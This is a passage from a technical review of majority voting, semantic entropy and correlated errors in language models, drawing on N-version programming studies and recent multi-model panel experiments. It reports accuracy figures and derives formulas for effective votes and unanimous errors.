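Multiple-choice questions can also make a model's samples agree because the model may favour a particular letter, whichever answer it labels. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though these estimates are rough because there were only 48 questions. A developer could reduce this effect by shuffling the options between samples, so that votes for a favoured letter are spread over different answers.

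Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions:

| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Majority answer wrong when at least 80% of samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (main study) | 48% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 36% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had an error rate of 43% when its samples strongly agreed. Opus's samples agreed that strongly on 88% of the questions, so its 36% error rate comes from about 15 wrong answers and could easily be off by ten points or more. Its overall accuracy is also surprisingly low for a model released in 2026. Ding asked for direct answers and suspects that some of the GPQA questions are ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. The request for direct answers or such flaws could have lowered the scores. The check shows that repeated errors didn't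 disappear with GPT-4.1, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for current models.

### How reasoning changes the errors

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how this affects voting by comparing each Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched on and off. The comparison covered two model sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks with eight samples per question.

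In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers sampled for the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on the competition problems in MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. It also rose when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off, so the increase isn't simply due to reasoning leaving a different set of questions unsolved.

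But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. Reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it removes so many others that a user is still much better off with it.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more certain. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement over a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

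*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that when a sample from Qwen2.5 7B disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the next option. This is likely because the reasoning the model has already written practically settles the letter, whether that reasoning is good or bad. Among samples for the same question, the size of the probability gap did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

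### Voting over whole agent runs

Agents that search for information can also repeat an error because several runs start with the same poor search query. These runs find the same pages and may well reach the same wrong conclusion. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from more than one text. The agents could search a fixed collection, open a text or give a final answer. Four models answered each question ten times, making 8,000 runs in total.

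The table shows how often the answer was right with a single run, with a vote, and with a rule that gives an answer only if all three of three runs agree:

| Model | One run | Vote of 3 | Vote of 10 | Only if all 3 agree | Share of questions answered under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
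| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting among three answers added between 0.1 and 2.0 points. Even voting across ten complete runs removed only about 17% of Llama's errors, 11% of Claude's and 4% of GPT-5's, and it made Gemini slightly worse.

Mehta contrasts these small gains with those Wang and colleagues reported, and attributes the difference to early mistakes that commit an agent to the wrong path. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of working in several steps.

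Mehta counted 61% of Claude's errors as repeated, compared with 25% of Llama's, which fits with Llama gaining most from the vote. However, Mehta judged repetition by actions rather than answers. An error counted as repeated if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and the most common answer was wrong.

The scoring also inflates the figures somewhat, because about 30% of the supposed repeated errors on the hardest questions were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". Even so, the models differ greatly. Claude made fewer errors than Llama overall but made repeated errors on 10% of all questions, compared with 5.5% for Llama. A more accurate model can therefore gain less from voting and still make more of the errors that voting can't fix.

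### Choosing an answer or declining to give one

In Mehta's results, the same runs were much more useful for deciding when to abstain than for choosing an answer. A vote always returns something, however divided the samples are. A system that abstains uses the division itself as a warning. The two approaches differ only when the samples disagree:

| | Most common answer is right | Most common answer is wrong |
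|---|---|---|
| **Samples mostly agree** | Both methods give the right answer | Both methods give the wrong answer |
| **Samples mostly disagree** | A vote gives the right answer, and abstaining withholds it | A vote gives a wrong answer, and abstaining prevents it |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so a system that required agreement would have answered "I don't know". Model B gave the same wrong answer, 1871, nine times, and neither voting nor requiring agreement helps in that case.

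Requiring three runs to agree raised accuracy on answered questions by 6 to 14 points for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but it also left many questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Claude gets about 81 or 82 right and 18 or 19 wrong. With the rule, Claude gets 54 right and between 7 and 8 wrong, and leaves 38 unanswered. The rule therefore loses about 27 right answers to prevent 11 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

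With Gemini, the rule left about a third of the questions unanswered but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, because all three runs agreed on so many of Gemini's wrong answers.

Agreement between runs was also a better guide to whether an answer was right than asking the models how sure they were. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On 100 of the questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' stated confidence.

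Developers can also use disagreement to save money. Ding calculated that stopping once a clear consensus forms would take 60% fewer samples, with no increase in errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tests a similar rule, which accepts an answer if at least six of eight samples agree and otherwise takes a vote of 64. The rule used about two thirds as many samples as always taking 64, with the same accuracy. So agreement can show when more votes are unlikely to change the result, even where it is weak evidence that the result is right.

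### Semantic entropy

Answers are easy to compare when they are numbers or letters, but sentences are harder because different wording can have the same meaning, as in "The lighthouse opened in 1874" and "It dates from 1874". Wang and colleagues suggested that low agreement could show when a model is unsure, but their method needed answers in a fixed form. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later developed the best-known method for measuring disagreement in free text, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

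The method starts with ten samples for a question. A language model then judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into the same group. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

In a simpler version, $P(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A system can abstain, warn the user or start a search when the entropy is above a threshold.

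In the lighthouse example, model A's ten samples contain the right year, 1874, four times and six other years once each, which gives an entropy of 1.75. Model B's samples contain 1871 nine times and 1874 once, which gives an entropy of 0.33. A system that abstained when entropy exceeded 1 would withhold model A's most common answer, which is correct, and return model B's, which is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues' method targets what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors like model B's, where a model is consistently wrong because of bad training data, faulty reasoning or training that rewards misleading answers. They argue that these errors have different causes and need separate solutions.

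Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy calculated from the wording alone. Because the test included wrong answers of every kind, even those the method can't detect, a score that high suggests that scattered errors were a large share of the wrong answers from the 2023 Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models in the study. Tan and colleagues found that scattered errors decline as models grow, which is a reason to expect less from the method with stronger models.

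Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on the two kinds of error separately. Althoubi reports that its AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is worse than guessing. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is lowest when every sample means the same thing. A self-consistent error therefore looks at least as reliable as any right answer.

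### Attempts to detect repeated errors

One response is to train models to vary their wrong answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of general knowledge questions. The paper proposes further training that encourages more varied answers when the model is uncertain, so that semantic entropy can detect it. This can only help if the model is in some sense uncertain, so a misconception it has learned thoroughly would probably remain.

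*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses information that is lost before sampling begins. A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores for the tokens, so scores of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues suspect that higher scores indicate material the model knows well from training. Their method groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, then averages the raw token scores in each group and treats a low average as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

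This method isn't guaranteed to work, because ordinary training rewards the right probabilities and doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Ma and colleagues tested it on Chinese and English factual questions with Qwen3 8B and a model from Baidu's ERNIE family. Over all questions, its AUROC was 3 to 6 points higher than that of semantic entropy.

The more relevant test covered only questions on which all samples agreed. In some datasets, nearly half of those answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all samples agree, so its AUROC on this test is exactly 0.50, no better than chance. Semantic Energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67. The model's internal signals can therefore help detect repeated errors, but even in the best result, Semantic Energy rated a wrong answer as more reliable than a right one in about a third of comparisons.

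## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Other models can outvote a model that always gives the same wrong answer, if enough of them answer correctly. Whether enough do depends on how often separately built models fail on the same questions. Software engineers faced the same problem with ordinary programs in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voting program outputs the majority answer. The method's expected reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a small anti-missile program that takes simulated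 radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

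Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities.

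The figure of 126 is calculated as if every input were equally hard. Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into Condorcet's formula makes the same simplification. The excess may therefore come largely from inputs that are hard for any programmer. Even then, the voting program still receives several failures at once.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students objected. They argued that a casual classroom process with too little testing had produced the faults, and they pointed to their own experiment with six programs, which had only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that these shared failures are what matter. The UCLA group had published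 no failure rates, so its experiment couldn't show whether the programs failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested independence and also rejected it. One of the critics was on the NASA study's team.

Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger case, although Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable in 2005, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Lyu was one of the critics). But Knight and Leveson never concluded that voting was useless, and in their own experiment it removed roughly 94% of failures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a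 million.

Interest in N-version programming is reviving because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in over 350 language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's and Stanford University's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

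| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column differs because Helm's questions have three wrong options and most of HuggingFace's have nine. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

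Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, put nine questions to GPT-4o 1,200 times each, with the options in random order and without the passages the questions were about. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Two models will agree well above the chance rate if the same wrong option is plausible to both, so the gap between 60% and 33% is a poor measure of how much the models have in common. The 60% rate is still the one that matters for predicting a vote, whatever its cause. The rate was higher on the 15-model benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

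None of these rates shows how often two models are both wrong in the first place. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, keep the two things apart:

$$\mathrm{CWA} = J \times E$$

Correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA) is the product of $J$ and $E$. Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, $J$ is the share that both get wrong. $E$ is how often their answers match when both are wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions and both are wrong on 10%. At least one is then wrong on 30%, so $J$ is one third. If $E$ is 60%, CWA is 20%, and the models give the same wrong answer on 6% of all questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, they would do so on only 1.3%.

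Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree on their errors. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement and having the same base architecture added 8, with other features held constant. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered far more on Helm, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 or 14 points more often than an average pair, compared with 5 points on HuggingFace.

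Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 and 0.38. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a larger difference, with 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but whether two models shared a family hardly affected how often they accepted the same false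 claim.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy even if the models have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

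$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions and calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If every question has $m$ options and the models give the right one an average probability of $a_1$ and $a_2$, then

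$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

For two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of their answers, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Kim and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with a different measure, so the trend is unlikely to come from the choice of formula.

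But $\kappa_p$ has two of the weaknesses already described. It assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. It also uses one average accuracy for all questions, so it can rise above zero just because the same questions are hard for all the models. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain the trend and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

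### Why better models may err more alike

Part of the trend may simply be a matter of which errors are left. Suppose that 2% of questions are traps on which every model gives the same wrong answer. On the other 98%, two equally accurate models make independent errors, spread evenly over three wrong options. Now compare a weak pair with a strong pair:

| | Weak pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate on ordinary questions | 30% | 5% |
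| Both wrong, as a share of all questions | 10.8% | 2.2% |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of all questions | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 46% | 93% |

The strong models' errors appear twice as similar as the weak models' errors, but the strong pair gives the same wrong answer less than half as often. When the two models in a pair agree, their answer is wrong about 9% of the time for the weak pair and 2% for the strong pair. So if better models make more similar errors, voting can remove a smaller share of the errors that remain, but the models' agreement isn't necessarily less trustworthy.

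*Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes in its economic model that as AI models become more capable, their individual errors disappear faster than the errors they share. It bases this assumption on Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence.

The leftover questions are probably only part of the explanation. When Althoubi switched reasoning on in a single model, its wrong answers matched more often, even on questions it got wrong in both settings. Better reasoning may lead models to the same tempting mistake where weaker models would have guessed. It is unclear whether this also happens between models from different companies, because neither leaderboard study compared weak and strong pairs on a fixed set of questions that all the models got wrong.

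### Nine votes that count as two

Correlated votes carry less information than the same number of independent ones, and a formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. Score each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\phi$. The variance of the average of $k$ scores is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\phi\bigr]$$

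The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple applied this to nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, with an average error correlation of 0.391, so

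$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As the number of judges $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\phi$, which is about 2.6 here. Five judges count as 1.95 independent votes, and a hundred with the same correlation would count as 2.52.

The result hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The panel counted as 2.35 and 2.48 votes on two other sets of sentences, and as 1.99 votes on a task of choosing the better of two replies.

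Correlated errors reduce the value of extra answers even more for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to know exactly. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers with that correlation are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Errors from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which reduces 30 answers to the equivalent of 1.10. A model's answers to a given question again varied independently around their average, but averaging more of them can't remove the error in that average.

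### What a unanimous panel is worth

All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 90.9% of those unanimous verdicts were right. If the judges had the same error rates but their errors were independent, about 99.98% would have been right. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimity is useful evidence that a verdict is right, though some unanimous verdicts were wrong.

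All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The figures for unanimity imply that the judges all gave the same wrong label on 29 of these pairs and split between different wrong labels on the other 22, so disagreement signaled a possible error on fewer than half of them. The mistakes also leaned toward "contradiction", which made up half of the wrong labels on the 51 pairs but was the right answer for only about a sixth of all pairs.

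Shared difficulty, as Kohli measured it, explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. When he grouped the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. But a pair that people find easy can still mislead language models, and his method would count the resulting errors as dependence that difficulty doesn't explain.

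Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people because he simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels at random from the same 100 annotators whose majority had set the right answer. A misconception shared by most annotators would therefore be scored as correct. The result shows that the models depart from the human majority in similar ways, but it is weak evidence that a panel of people would outperform them on a question with an objective answer.

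### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The effective number of votes uses only correlations between pairs, and these don't determine how a vote turns out. Suppose three models, A, B and C, are each wrong on half of the questions, in one of these two patterns:

| Questions | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | None | C |
| Second quarter | A and C | A |
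| Third quarter | B and C | B |
| Last quarter | A and B | A, B and C |

In both patterns, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number of votes is three. Yet the majority is wrong on 75% of the questions in the first pattern and 25% in the second. The all-wrong rate doesn't determine the majority's error rate either, since it is zero in the first pattern, where the majority is wrong more often, and 25% in the second. It does limit how accurate any method of choosing among the models' answers can be, because every available answer is wrong when all the models are wrong.

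Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%, and a more detailed one that used each pair's correlation separately predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the difference to problems that all the models get wrong together, which pairwise correlations can't represent. With only 17 such problems, a few wrong answer keys or grading mistakes would change the estimate considerably.

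### Where shared errors come from

Some apparent shared errors come from mistakes in the test. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Faulty answer keys can't account for most of the correlation, though. Half of the model pairs in Bradley's data shared more than 4,500 errors, and even the least similar pair agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Ambiguity isn't the main cause either, at least for Kohli's judges. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of the annotators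 agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes.

Models could also make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions if they favour the same letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a preference among 24 models, but it came mostly from one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

Shared training data, including its misconceptions, is the most obvious explanation for what remains, but there is little direct evidence for it. In Bradley's comparison, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which its developer trained heavily on computer code, made unusual errors. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct also made unusual errors, but its base model and its successor did not, so unusual data can't be the only cause.

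*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also proposes that overlapping data and similar training from human feedback explain why the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations don't necessarily mean that the models made the same avoidable mistakes, because error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who both say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors, even if nobody could have made a better forecast.

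Some evidence suggests that similar training methods contribute to shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased more strongly with accuracy among instruction-tuned models. They also found that using an alternative architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse, which suggests that what models learn matters more than the network's architecture. Tieman and Markou measured how well two models' replies to unrelated prompts compress together, as a sign of shared structure in the text. Among 38 models, pairs whose replies shared less structure had somewhat fewer wrong answers in common on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Either similar training or similar data could cause both patterns. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also finds shared blind spots in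 models with no common lineage but does not establish the cause.

Developers may also train one model on another's outputs. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out 200 tasks. On one measure of how models use tools, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a second measure, its similarity to both models rose by nearly the same amount. The experiment shows that training on another model's outputs can transfer its habits, but the researchers didn't test whether the Qwen model also picked up Claude's factual errors.

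Evidence that models from different companies make the same confident errors is also limited. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both had usually chosen it in most of their samples. But each comparison had only about a dozen such questions, so the match rate wasn't clearly higher than the models' general preferences for certain options would produce.

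Separating these causes would require models that differ in only one respect, such as two trained by the same method on texts with no overlap. Even those would probably share some mistakes. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked alone, some of them 3,000 miles apart, yet more than one overlooked the case of a 180-degree angle.

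## Does a vote across different models beat the best single model?

Models from different companies share many, but not all, of their errors. A vote across them should therefore correct some mistakes that a single model repeats across samples, and in most experiments it does. The vote is usually more accurate than the average model in the panel, but rarely more accurate than the best one.

### Choosing among twelve solutions

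*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks and compared three ways of choosing one. Self-consistency chooses the most common answer. In self-scoring, the model rates each of its solutions from 0 to 10 and a program picks the highest-rated one. In the third method, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the problem without seeing the twelve solutions, and a program picks the solution whose answer most of these three models reached.

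The last column of the table is the share of problems on which at least one of the twelve solutions was right:

| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Mixed panel | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
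| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The mixed panel came first on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, it found a correct solution for all 17 problems that had one, compared with 11 for self-consistency and 9 for self-scoring. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the six-problem lead is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). The panel also led when DeepSeek wrote the twelve solutions, scoring 83.3% to self-consistency's 63.3%. On GPQA, the panel's lead with Qwen's solutions was small enough to be due to chance.

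Liu also had four models, Qwen and the three others, vote directly with one answer each. They scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for 32 samples from Qwen. When Liu replaced DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the direct vote scored 90.0%. A developer with access to those models would do much better using their answers than having them pick among Qwen's.

These comparisons are with Qwen, which seems to have been one of the weaker voters on AIME 2024. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek from the four-model vote raised its accuracy from 70% to 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Claude or Kimi alone might therefore have done as well as the panel. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, the vote scored 90.9%, while the best single model scored 93.3% and the worst 81.1%. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat its strongest member when the members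 are very unequal.

A fairer test compared panels of two to four different models with the same number of samples from one model. The single-model results were averaged over all four models, so that individual answers were equally accurate on both sides before voting. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA was between −0.8 and +3.6 points. So mixing models can help even when it doesn't bring in stronger ones, but on this evidence the benefit varies a lot between benchmarks.

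### Suspiciously low scores

The four-model vote was right on 45.8% of MMLU-Pro questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four voters, scored 85.0% when Chen tested it on a sample from the same benchmark. On GPQA, the vote scored 36.9%, while the same Claude model had scored 63% in Ding's small check.

The decoding settings don't explain the gap. Liu used ordinary ones, a temperature of 0.8 for the twelve solutions and greedy decoding for the panel. Grading may be part of the problem. On six GPQA questions, all four models gave the same answer and the program marked it wrong, but two of those answers were correct and only formatted differently, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". This suggests the program compared written answers on at least some questions, although Liu describes matching option letters. The prompt also required numbered steps in a strict format, which may have restricted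 the models' reasoning.

Every method was graded the same way, so the ranking may well hold, but the size of the gains on GPQA and MMLU-Pro is hard to trust. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to grade, so grading errors are less of a concern for those results, though they come from a small number of problems.

### How often a whole panel gives the same wrong answer

Liu derives a formula for the probability that all $M$ models give the same wrong answer, an error that no vote can detect. The formula uses the models' average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the chance $s$ that a model gives one particular wrong answer when it errs.

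The chance $p$ of a right answer varies from question to question. Liu assumes that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean $a$ and enough spread to produce the correlation $\rho$. For a given question the models err independently, so all of them err with probability $(1-p)^M$ and all choose the common wrong answer with probability $s^M$. Averaging over questions gives

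$$P(\text{same wrong answer}) = s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Each fraction is the chance that the next model errs when the $j$ models before it have all erred. With five models, an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4, the first model errs 20% of the time. If every earlier model has erred, the second errs 52% of the time, the third 66%, the fourth 73% and the fifth 78%. The product of these five probabilities is the chance that all five models err, which is 3.9%, compared with 0.03% for independent models. If $s$ is 0.9, all five choose the common wrong answer in 59% of those cases, so the panel is unanimously wrong on about 2.3% of questions.

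Liu tested a version that allows several common wrong answers. For the four-model panel, it predicted unanimous errors on 0.6% of MATH-500 problems (0.4% measured), 3.0% of GPQA questions (3.0% measured) and 15.5% of MMLU-Pro questions (14.3% measured). The largest gap was on OlympiadBench, with 2.2% predicted and 4.0% measured. The close match on GPQA is partly luck, since the measured rate falls to 2.0% without the two misgraded answers.

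Unanimous agreement was the most reliable sign of a correct answer where models' wrong answers tend to differ. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they agreed on 13% of questions and were right on only 76.9% of those.

### Averaging estimates

When answers are numbers, a program can average them instead of counting votes, so an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. The average of 30 estimates, ten from each model, was more accurate than a typical single estimate on all eight tasks.

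That result was certain in advance. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the estimates and $t$ is the true value, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - t\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - t|$$

so the error of the average can never exceed the average error. The largest gain came on the subway question, where averaging cut the error from 109.5% to 72.1%. But Claude's own estimates, averaged over 30 separate runs, were off by only 40.7%.

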